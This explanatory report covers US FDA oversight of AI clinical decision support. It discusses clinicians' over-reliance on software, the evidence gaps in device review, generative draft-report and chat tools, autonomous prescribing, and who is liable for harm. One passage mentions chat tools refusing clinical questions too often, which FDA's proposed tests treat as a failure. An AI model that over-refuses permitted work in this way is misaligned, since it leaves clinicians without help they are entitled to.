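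Even the separate rows don't show how many answers the radiologists changed. The fall from 120 right readings to 60 could mean that they abandoned 60 right answers, or that they abandoned 75 and corrected 15 others. To find out, the maker has to compare each radiologist's two readings of the same scan, as the lung pathology researchers did. The reader study already produces the necessary data, so the comparison takes almost no extra work.

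In the draft, FDA recommends analysing results by patient characteristics, disease, hospital, equipment and, where relevant, the user's skill, but does not mention separately analysing the cases in which the software was wrong. Such an analysis would also be imprecise in many studies, because accurate software makes few errors. In the invented study, the 200 readings of scans that the software got wrong come from only 20 scans, so two or three unusually persuasive errors could change the result. A maker could add more scans that the software is known to get wrong, as long as it left them out of the overall average.

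### Usability testing and labelling

FDA expects makers to do human factors validation, a formal test of how people use the product, if a device involves a "critical task". A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. For other devices, makers can decide whether usability testing would help show that they have controlled a risk.

An ordinary usability test may miss over-reliance. Fifteen doctors might all explain correctly that a score of 80 means a high risk of sepsis, but that would not show whether they would question an 80 for a patient who looked well. To find that out, testers would have to include some wrong scores and record what the doctors did next. FDA suggests that makers of complex devices could run a small clinical study of how users interpret the output and what action they take, but it does not suggest including deliberate errors.

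Labelling should cover the device's degree of automation and known limitations. It should also cover much of what FDA recommends that developers of exempt tools disclose, such as the training data and accuracy in different groups. FDA cites research in which such information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But people can become more willing to use a device without getting better at recognising its errors, so this effect could increase over-reliance as easily as reduce it. FDA also cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control".

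### Automation bias in the draft guidance

FDA's draft on what evidence to submit for devices it can review does not use the term "automation bias". FDA discusses the bias in its guidance on which decision support is exempt, but it cannot demand evidence about products that qualify for the exemption.

In its draft, FDA adopts the principle that makers should consider the performance of the "Human-AI team", not only the model's. It acknowledges that users of software built on deep neural networks may be unable to verify "easily and independently" whether a recommendation is appropriate. It adds that users are more likely to misinterpret model output when they have little training in reading it, when they must act urgently, when no biological mechanism explains the result, and when the model keeps changing.

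Urgency and difficulty in verifying a recommendation are also grounds on which software can fail Criterion 4. FDA therefore accepts that some of the tools it regulates may be the ones clinicians are least able to check. This is consistent with the law, since FDA review is meant to make up for the missing check. But many of these devices are authorised as aids, on the understanding that a clinician will interpret the output and make the decision. If reviewers see only the software's accuracy, their review does not test how well clinicians do this.

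At the end of the draft, FDA illustrates this with an invented 510(k) summary for software that screens heart tracings for "Disease X", defined by a thickened heart wall. The maker tests the software on the records of 25,000 patients from five health systems. By FDA's calculation, if 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 168 of them, misses 32, and raises 136 false alarms.

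The summary says that doctors should use the result "jointly with clinician judgment" and that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. It also warns that gaps in information "may lead to overreliance on the device output", the draft's only use of the word "overreliance". It lists clinical validation, software testing, human factors testing and labelling as safeguards.

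The clinical validation in the example could not detect over-reliance, because it used old records and no doctor took part. A false alarm would normally lead to an ultrasound of the heart, which would correct the mistake. The 32 patients the software missed are at greater risk. Suppose doctors would have sent 12 of them for an ultrasound because of their symptoms, but send only five after seeing a negative result. Seven patients would then be worse off because of the software, and its accuracy figures would not show this. The human factors testing might show it, but the summary mentions only that the maker did the testing and followed FDA's guidance.

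### Monitoring after sale

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, but these reports are a poor way to find over-reliance because a hospital first has to recognise that something went wrong and connect it with the software. When a radiologist clears a woman whose cancer the software failed to mark, the software may have worked within its stated accuracy, and the hospital may record the case as a missed cancer without mentioning the software.

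A recall corrects a device but not the way clinicians use it. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some faults escape review.

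In the draft, FDA also encourages makers to plan active monitoring, because a model can become less accurate when patients, equipment or record systems change. The plan would describe how the maker will track accuracy, look for the causes of any decline, correct it and inform users. FDA lists changes in users' behaviour as one possible cause, which could include growing deference to the software.

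Whether a maker must have such a plan approved depends on the device's route to market. FDA generally does not require one in a 510(k) submission. It can require one as a special control when it classifies a new kind of device through the De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval for the riskiest devices. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

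Over-reliance can distort monitoring. The easiest way to monitor a diagnostic tool is to compare its output with the diagnosis the doctor later records. Suppose the tool is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000 and doctors accept 40 of those errors. The records will match the tool's output in those 40 cases, and its error rate will appear to be 6 per cent instead of 10. The tool will seem more accurate as doctors defer to it more. A monitor can avoid this by using evidence that does not depend on the doctor's conclusion, such as a biopsy or an independent second reading.

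A maker can ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. If FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. This lets makers correct faults quickly, but after an update the reader study may describe how clinicians responded to the errors of an older version.

### How much clinical evidence exists

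Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to find out how many authorised devices have been tested in clinical trials. They took all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, collected trial registrations from links in FDA's published summaries, and searched for papers on those trials. They also searched for papers on patient outcomes by device name. They found:

- 34 devices (2.5 per cent) with a linked trial registration;
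- 12 with results posted on the registry, and 12 with a peer-reviewed paper;
- 3 (0.2 per cent) evaluated on outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or a similar technical measure as their main outcome, and companies sponsored 32. Only nine trials reported any results for patient subgroups.

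These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The paper could easily miss a trial that FDA's summary did not link to. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, used a version of Transpara, a product FDA has cleared. It cannot be among the 34 because the paper lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States. The paper also describes the 34 trials as prospective, although its table classes four as retrospective.

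Some devices don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Software that reduces noise in a scan or measures the volume of an organ is too far removed from any treatment decision for a trial comparing death rates to be informative. A device without a registered trial may still have been tested in a reader study. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of public evidence does not prove that FDA's oversight was deficient.

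The published record gives hospitals too little information to judge most devices for themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023 and found study details in the public summaries of only 368. Six of those reported a randomised trial. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. A tool that was wrong about 10 per cent of 300 patients would make 30 errors, a small sample for estimating how clinicians respond to them.

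### Sepsis alarms with and without review

FDA classes sepsis alarms as devices because they inform urgent decisions, but the best-known one spread without FDA review. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered its sepsis model as part of the record system, so hospitals that already used Epic did not have to buy or connect a separate product. Wong and colleagues (2021), who tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, wrote that hundreds of US hospitals used it. Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote that more than half of all US hospitals did, which seems high.

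The Michigan team found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. If 70 of 1,000 hospitalised patients developed sepsis, the model would identify 23 of them and miss 47. It would raise alerts for 180 patients in total, so about seven in eight alerts would be false.

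With an alarm like this, nurses could ignore the 23 correct alerts among so many false ones (under-reliance), or watch a patient less closely because no alert had appeared (an error of omission). Wong and colleagues measured the alarm's accuracy but not how staff responded, so their study cannot show how often either happened.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has a somewhat different model, so good results at one are weaker evidence of how well it works at the others. FDA's final guidance of September 2022 made it clearer that the agency regards such alarms as devices.

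FDA did review the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, and authorised it in April 2024 through the De Novo route. The software combines blood tests, vital signs and other patient data into a score for the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Epic's model monitored hospital patients in general, whereas the ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection and have ordered a blood culture.

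That restriction greatly affects how far a doctor should trust a positive result. If 300 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis instead of 70, an alarm with the same error rates as in the example above would be right in about 45 per cent of its alerts, up from 13 per cent. The restriction also means that the ImmunoScore cannot help a patient whose infection nobody has suspected.

FDA recommends testing accuracy at independent hospitals, which would probably have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model before it spread. That is a strong argument for review. But the main published study of the ImmunoScore measured how well the score predicted sepsis, not whether doctors who saw it made better decisions. A doctor might still withhold antibiotics from a feverish patient because of a low score. FDA's authorisation gives her good reason to think that low scores are usually right, but it does little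 to help her recognise when a particular score is wrong.

### How much more FDA should ask for

Critics of the present system can argue that a label leaving the decision to the clinician shifts an untested burden onto her. The software has a known error rate, and the maker presents it as an aid, so its safety depends partly on clinicians catching the errors. Yet in the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians often failed to catch it, and FDA's draft acknowledges that they may be unable to verify the output. If FDA counts the clinician's judgment as a safeguard, the maker should have to show that this safeguard works, just as the maker would for an automatic cut-off switch. Whether the label also shifts legal blame is a separate question.

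When a device has been tested in a reader study, its maker can fairly reply that the study tested the clinician together with the software, and that patients need better average results. This reply does not apply to devices authorised mainly on the accuracy of the software alone. Even with a reader study, a hospital cannot tell whether the benefit will continue if the software's accuracy changes.

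The objection to stricter demands is that they would delay useful tools. If software helps radiologists find six more of every 100 cancers, delaying it by a year means they miss those cancers for another year. Trials of patient outcomes can also be very large. Researchers would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 9 per cent. Few small companies could pay for that, and the software might be several versions out of date by the time the trial ended. Stricter demands could also encourage some makers to redesign their products to qualify for the exemption, and FDA would then not review those products at all.

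This is a good argument against requiring an outcome trial for every device, but leaving these trials to the market has produced few of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance rather than evidence of benefit, and that insurers may pay for cleared devices that have not been shown to help patients. A company that pays for a large trial therefore risks a bad result for little immediate return.

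Evidence about over-reliance is much cheaper to collect than evidence about deaths. Where a maker already has a reader study, FDA could ask for one more table showing how often readers abandoned a right answer when the software was wrong. That would take an analyst a few days and not delay the product. A sepsis alarm has no reader study to reanalyse, so its maker would have to test doctors and nurses on simulated cases, some with a false alert and some with no alert for a deteriorating patient. That would add some cost and time, but far less than a trial with 27,000 patients.

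## Draft reports, chat tools and agents

When software gives one result per patient, counting the right answers that clinicians abandon is fairly simple. Generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content) often gives free text, which is harder to score as right or wrong.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the features that FDA believes distinguish generative AI tools. The tools accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs and perform several subtasks, and they can change whenever someone alters the model, the prompts or the sources they search. These features make it harder to tell whether a tool supports a decision or makes it.

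A text box that accepts any question makes intended use hard to limit. A company may sell a tool for looking up drug doses, but a doctor can type in a patient's symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. The tool will probably answer unless the developer has built it to refuse.

The form of the answer varies too. Suppose a chat tool normally returns a list of treatments, which Criterion 3 allows, but names a single drug in one answer out of 20. A doctor who asks it 20 questions in a day has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer. The developer can say how often the tool returns a list, but can't promise that it always will.

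A conversation can also move gradually from information to direction. A doctor might ask what causes low sodium in older people, then enter her patient's drugs, then ask which is the likeliest cause. By the fourth answer, the tool's output is that stopping the diuretic would be reasonable. Each reply follows from her question, but together they have moved from textbook information to a treatment recommendation for one patient. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA notes that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

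Fluent wording may add to over-reliance. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics, said at an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI that the humanlike presentation gives users an impression of real intelligence "whether there is real intelligence or not", RAPS reported.

### A drafted radiology report

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. Cognita Chest X-Ray, which received FDA's breakthrough designation in March 2026, helps radiologists interpret the images and drafts preliminary findings. Aidoc announced the same designation in June for First Read, which also drafts preliminary report text. The designation eases development and review of certain innovative devices for serious conditions, but it does not authorise their sale.

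Both products analyse images, so they fail Criterion 1 and are devices regardless of how carefully a radiologist reviews the text. Her review still matters for safety because the draft is supposed to enter the patient's record only after she has corrected it.

To check a draft report properly, a radiologist has to look for each of its findings in the X-ray, then search the X-ray for anything the draft left out. She may also need the patient's earlier scans to check a statement that something is new or unchanged. Reading the draft for good sense isn't enough, because a well-written report on another patient's chest would also make sense.

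Suppose a draft report on a 68-year-old smoker's chest X-ray lists an enlarged heart, a little fluid at the base of the left lung, and otherwise clear lungs. If the fluid is really on the right, the radiologist can find the mistake in seconds because she knows from the draft where to look. But if the X-ray also shows a small nodule partly hidden behind the collarbone and the draft omits it, nothing in the text directs her to it. To check that the lungs are otherwise clear, she has to search both of them, as she would have without a draft.

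That phrase is also worse than a missing mark on an image, because it is a written statement that there is no nodule, and the radiologist signs it. Software that only fails to mark a nodule makes no written claim about it.

As with FDA's hypothetical heart-tracing software, a false finding often leads to another test that corrects it, but an omission can result in no further testing because the family doctor receives a reassuring report.

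With a draft report, the radiologist also starts from an existing interpretation of the X-ray and decides whether to change it, instead of forming her own and dictating it. The mammography pilot gives some reason to expect more missed findings with drafts, because its readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. But marks on an image may not affect readers as prose does.

A hospital could look for this problem in its reading times. If a radiologist normally spends two minutes looking at an X-ray and one minute dictating, a draft can save at most the minute of dictation, less the time spent reading and correcting the draft. If her total falls from three minutes to 75 seconds, she must also be spending less time looking at the X-ray. That might be harmless if the draft helps her look in the right places, but the hospital would have reason to check.

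Counting her edits would be less informative, because she might reword ten sentences to suit her style and leave the incorrect one unchanged. An audit with planted errors would be a more direct test, as long as it counted false findings and omissions in the signed reports separately.

An X-ray normally stays on file, but the evidence behind other draft documents may not, which can make them harder to check. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, reports an FDA concern that software summarising a conversation between patient and clinician could insert a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. The clinician might notice the error that evening, but a colleague who opens the record six months later can't check it against the conversation unless the clinic kept a recording.

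### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says it does not appear to have. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. But the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a narrow language-model function supervised by a clinician.

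The disagreement may be about which devices to count. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol inside the product determines the clinical content. UpDoc would therefore belong in a count of all devices containing a language model, but not in a count limited to devices whose generated text contains the medical judgment, as a drafted X-ray report does. This makes UpDoc's clearance weak evidence about how FDA would judge a draft-report tool.

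### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq. Formal guidance could take years. FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years after its 2021 action plan, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

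The paper also leaves open which generative tools are devices. FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative functions now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but doesn't say which. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* notes that the paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. A developer still has to apply the four criteria to find out whether a chat tool is exempt.

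For tools that are devices, FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out four levels for what the software does: giving non-directive information, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show why it wants to consider both how much the software does on its own and how serious the medical situation is. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks as high risk, while advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk, although the software only gives advice in both cases. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after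 a stroke.

FDA has not placed particular products on the axes. Three of the tools discussed here might fit as follows:

| Tool | What it does | Consequence of a wrong output | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft chest X-ray report for a radiologist | Mostly informs, but directs action if it recommends a further scan | Limited for an old scar, severe for a missed collapsed lung | A user who isn't a radiologist |
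| Chat tool for doctors | Informs at first, and may direct action later in the conversation | Depends on the question | Urgent questions, or a specialist question from a generalist |
| System that renews prescriptions without a clinician's approval | Acts autonomously | Limited for many drugs, severe for some, such as blood thinners | More dangerous drugs, or patients whose health is changing |

The first two tools cover a range on both axes, so they are hard to place with a method that is supposed to give each function a position. FDA is considering whether to judge a chat tool by how a whole conversation would realistically go instead of by its first answer. It also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a directive output less directive.

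Lenz compares the two axes to the standard assessment of device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. More autonomous software gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But this depends on how good the oversight is. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 orders and 50 are wrong. If a supervising doctor catches 90 per cent of the wrong orders, five reach patients. If she catches 30 per cent, 35 do, compared with 50 if nobody checks. A supervised system could therefore be nearly as risky as an autonomous one, and FDA could not tell whether it was without testing how well the supervisor catches errors.

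The user's skill matters for the same reason. FDA asks whether risk is higher when generalists rather than specialists use a tool, and considers that patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA connects this concern with the independent-review condition in Criterion 4. An emergency doctor alone at night can't check a drafted X-ray report as well as a radiologist can, even though both see the same text.

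### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Testers cannot try every question users might ask a chat tool. FDA observes that examiners don't test doctors on every possible case either, and suggests a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on clinicians' training. The maker would first benchmark the finished product in non-clinical tests, then confirm its performance in realistic conditions.

Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might test, including whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose when a user pushes it to go further, indicates when an answer is uncertain, handles doses and units correctly, and gives consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question. Repetition matters because a rare error is easy to miss. If a tool gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time, a tester who checks 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous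 ones. The tester would need about 300 answers, none of them dangerous, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

This list includes automation bias under communication, whereas FDA's 2025 draft on AI devices never used the term. But a non-clinical test can only show whether the software writes in a way likely to invite deference, such as sounding certain about a doubtful diagnosis, not whether doctors actually defer to it.

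The second stage could show this, depending on the method the maker chooses. FDA names five:

- The maker can run the software on records of past patients, but no doctor then acts on the output.
- In "shadow deployment" the software runs during live care and staff do not see its output, so they cannot over-rely on it.
- Trained actors can play patients. This could reveal over-reliance if a doctor uses the tool during the encounter and some of its output is wrong.
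- Clinicians can judge the output on real cases. People asked to grade an answer are probably more critical than a doctor who wants to finish a clinic.
- A prospective study can follow real use, and could measure over-reliance if it records what clinicians would have decided alone.

FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. It could therefore authorize a draft-report tool based on the quality of its drafts, without anyone counting the errors that radiologists leave uncorrected.

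The comparison with medical training is also imperfect. A doctor who passes her exams can usually do simpler things that the exams didn't cover, whereas a model may answer a hard question and fail an easy one. Her hospital can also expect her abilities to stay much the same from week to week, but a product built on another company's model may change when that company updates the model. The update could introduce the same fault at every hospital that uses the product.

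### Agents that carry out several steps

An agentic system might read a blood result, draft a dose change, send the order to a pharmacy, message the patient and book a repeat test. Hall Render notes that agents that handle documentation, patient outreach or care coordination may fall outside FDA's device authority, while an agent that takes clinically significant action may fall within it. FDA asks whether agents need extra testing or oversight because of their autonomy, their use of tools and the reduced opportunity for human review, but it proposes no separate rules for them.

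It is hard to decide when a clinician should review an agent's work. If the agent takes eight steps for each of 40 patients and she must approve every step, she will get 320 requests and probably stop reading them. If she approves only the final result, she may not see that the second step used last year's blood test. FDA's list of test elements includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which seems a sensible compromise. A clinician can cancel a booked appointment fairly easily, but she can't recall a dose the patient has swallowed. The checkpoint would still have to show her the facts behind the order, such as the date of the blood test.

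### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for closer monitoring once the device is on sale. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, but recognises that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

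Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one set of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for this change since 2024, but its point about changing software is good. Lenz is more doubtful that FDA will go through with it. FDA has suggested before that later data could make up for uncertainty at authorisation, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept that in practice.

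Patients could be harmed before monitoring detected a problem, and detection is slow when samples are small. Suppose a tool produces 20,000 outputs a month, 0.5 per cent of them seriously wrong, and independent clinicians review 200. They would expect to find one serious error a month. If an update doubled the error rate, they would expect to find two, which could easily be chance, while the tool produced 100 more serious errors every month. Reviewing more outputs would help, as would reviewing the riskiest ones first.

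Reviewers who check a tool's outputs will also miss over-reliance unless they see what the clinician did next. For a draft-report tool, they would need the draft, the signed report and the X-ray. They could then find errors the radiologist corrected, errors she left in and, occasionally, correct statements she removed.

### What the comments disputed

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology firms.

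One dispute is about how much should depend on a tool's position on the two axes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports considering both autonomy and consequences, but wants FDA to use them to plan tests and safeguards, not to decide a device's legal class or route to market. It fears that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design with the categories in mind instead of the actual risk. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since the difference between informing and directing "is not self-evident". That request is reasonable, because FDA has already struggled to explain the same difference under Criterion 3.

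The Chamber disagrees with treating tools as riskier merely because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that raises a topic for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It thinks FDA should consider every step from output to treatment, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". This is a better test than the user's job title alone, provided the maker shows how often such reviewers catch wrong outputs.

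The Chamber also objected to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a system works reliably and where it doesn't. Those results are more useful to a clinician deciding when to trust a tool, because a pass on a general competency test might encourage her to trust it everywhere.

Commentators also differ on whether FDA could carry out its ideas under existing law. Lenz thinks the premarket suggestions fit current processes but some of the monitoring might need new powers. According to Mondaq's account of the paper's break with the past, the approach as a whole would almost certainly require Congress to act. This argument had already come up before the paper, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. The industry group AdvaMed held that FDA's powers were already sufficient, while the American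 College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

### The chat tools doctors already use

Doctors can use generative AI before FDA sets its policy. They can ask clinical questions of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or of a medical service such as OpenEvidence, which cites published research in its answers. The legal status of these tools depends on their intended use and the four criteria. Arnold & Porter notes that the discussion paper does not change FDA's decision support policy.

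A company that offers a chatbot for general purposes can argue that the chatbot is not a device, even if thousands of doctors ask it for diagnoses. The argument weakens if the company advertises the chatbot to hospitals for diagnosis or designs features for that use, because FDA can infer intent from either.

A chat tool sold to doctors for clinical questions has a medical purpose, so it must meet the four criteria to be exempt. Within ten minutes, one doctor could ask it questions that fall on different sides of the line:

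- She asks which drugs the guidelines recommend for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. A list with its sources could meet all four criteria.
- She describes a patient and asks for the best choice. A single recommendation fails Criterion 3, though FDA's enforcement discretion may cover it if only one option is clinically appropriate.
- She uploads a photograph of a rash and asks what it is. Software intended to analyse that image fails Criterion 1.
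- She asks what to give a patient who is deteriorating in front of her. Software intended for such urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, however good its references.

A cautious developer could block images and urgent questions, but a doctor might not say that her question is urgent, and a tool that refused too often would lose users. FDA also treats excessive refusal as a failure in its proposed tests.

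References make these tools' answers easier to check, but the answers also depend on how a doctor phrases her question. If she asks whether a swollen, painful knee is consistent with gout, an accurate answer is yes. The symptoms are also consistent with an infected joint, which needs urgent treatment, but she may not learn this unless she asks what else it could be. Checking the references would not keep her from relying on the incomplete answer, since they would support it.

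In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even doctors with AI training followed errors in AI advice, so a hospital that wants to know how its own doctors respond would have to test them itself.

### Systems meant to prescribe without a doctor

Some proposals drop the clinician's approval. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software could renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one.

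If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 120 per 10,000 later renewals. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well doctors do the same job. A doctor who signs a batch of renewals at the end of the day may not look up each patient's latest kidney test, while software could check it every time if the result is in the record. But a doctor who knows the patient might remember that the patient has started falling, or that his wife has taken over his pills because he forgets them.

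One advantage of an openly autonomous system over a nominally supervised one is that its makers have to show the software is safe on its own, because they can't cite a doctor's review as the safeguard. A hospital whose doctors approve nearly every AI suggestion unread may have much the same risk without evidence that the software is safe unsupervised.

Utah could relax its own rules for the pilot, but a state cannot waive federal device law. The decision support exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals, so it would be hard to claim for software that renews a prescription without a clinician.

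The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorised it and FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. A program that suggests the same drug to a doctor may not need FDA's authorisation, even if the doctor always accepts its suggestions. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

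## Who answers when a clinician follows the tool

A patient harmed when a clinician follows wrong software advice may be able to sue the clinician, the hospital that provided the software and the company that made it. FDA controls which devices companies may sell, but it does not decide who pays for an injury. That depends mostly on state law, and courts have not settled several of the relevant questions.

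### Malpractice and the standard of care

In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Courts generally rely on expert witnesses to establish that standard, as Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) explain in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*.

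A doctor is therefore not liable merely because she followed advice that turned out to be wrong. In the earlier example, the doctor trusted a low risk score although she knew that the patient's father and brother had died young of heart attacks. An expert could easily say that a competent doctor would have taken the family history into account. If the score had been wrong for a reason no doctor could have recognised, following it would probably have met the standard.

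The same test applies to a doctor who rejects correct advice. An emergency doctor who dismisses a bleed that the tool correctly flagged is liable if a competent doctor would have looked again and earlier treatment would have spared the patient some harm.

Courts have not settled how AI changes the standard of care. A doctor might defend herself by showing that most of her colleagues would also have followed the software, since common practice carries a lot of weight in malpractice cases. But if most of her colleagues used a tool, common practice could one day count against her for refusing it.

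Hospitals can be liable too. They are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and sometimes for their own, such as careless hiring. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate tool, limits its doctors to reviewing the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. If the doctors then approve a bad recommendation, the workload the clinic set is part of the cause. A patient could argue that the clinic was negligent in setting that workload, but it is uncertain how courts would treat the argument.

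### Claims against the maker

Product liability law covers injuries from defective products. A patient can claim that a product's design was unsafe, that a particular item was made with a fault, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. For some of these claims, the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Courts traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and they have not agreed on when software on its own counts as a product. If decision support software does not count as one, the patient usually has to prove negligence.

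A wrong answer also does not prove that the tool is defective. If a tool is right about 900 of every 1,000 patients, as its label states, it is working as designed when it gets the other 100 wrong. In many states, a patient who claims the design was defective has to show that the maker could reasonably have designed something safer. That is hard when the tool is a neural network and nobody can trace its errors to a particular design choice.

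The maker can also claim that the clinician is responsible. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, a maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. A software company could argue that it told doctors to use their own judgment and that the doctor's decision caused the injury. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine covers decision support.

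### What FDA authorisation or exemption changes

Federal law can block, or preempt, some state-law claims against device makers. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims about the design and labelling of a device with 510(k) clearance, partly because FDA had reviewed the device's equivalence to an earlier one rather than its safety directly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that premarket approval blocks most such claims.

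| Legal status of the software | Likely effect on a patient's claim against the maker |
|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Blocks most claims, unless the maker broke FDA's own requirements |
| Device with De Novo classification | Less settled, and may depend on the special controls FDA wrote |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Usually blocks nothing |
| Device under enforcement discretion | Probably blocks nothing, since FDA has not reviewed it |
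| Exempt software | Device preemption does not apply |

Because nearly all AI devices have 510(k) clearance, their makers seldom have this protection. Makers of exempt tools don't have it either, so avoiding FDA review does not protect a company from lawsuits.

Preemption does not protect the clinician, but a tool's regulatory status could still affect her case. If FDA authorised the tool, she could cite that as evidence that following it was reasonable. If the tool was exempt, the patient's lawyer could argue that following it was unreasonable, because it was exempted from FDA review on the premise that she could review the basis of its advice, and she did not. That argument has some force with a jury, though the exemption concerns what the maker intended and does not set a standard for clinicians.

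According to the American Medical Association's AI principles, a separate federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI. The AMA opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it.

### Where the clinician is most exposed

A clinician can follow or override a tool that is right or wrong:

| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
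|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | The patient gets the right care, so a claim is unlikely | The patient may be harmed, and the record may show a correct warning that the clinician rejected |
| **Tool wrong** | The patient may be harmed, but the clinician can say that the tool misled her | The patient gets the right care, so a claim is unlikely |

A clinician can be sued for following a wrong tool or for overriding a correct one, but overriding a correct tool looks worse afterwards because the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the tool found the disease in time. A clinician who overrides a wrong tool gets no corresponding benefit, because a patient who receives the right care has no grounds to sue.

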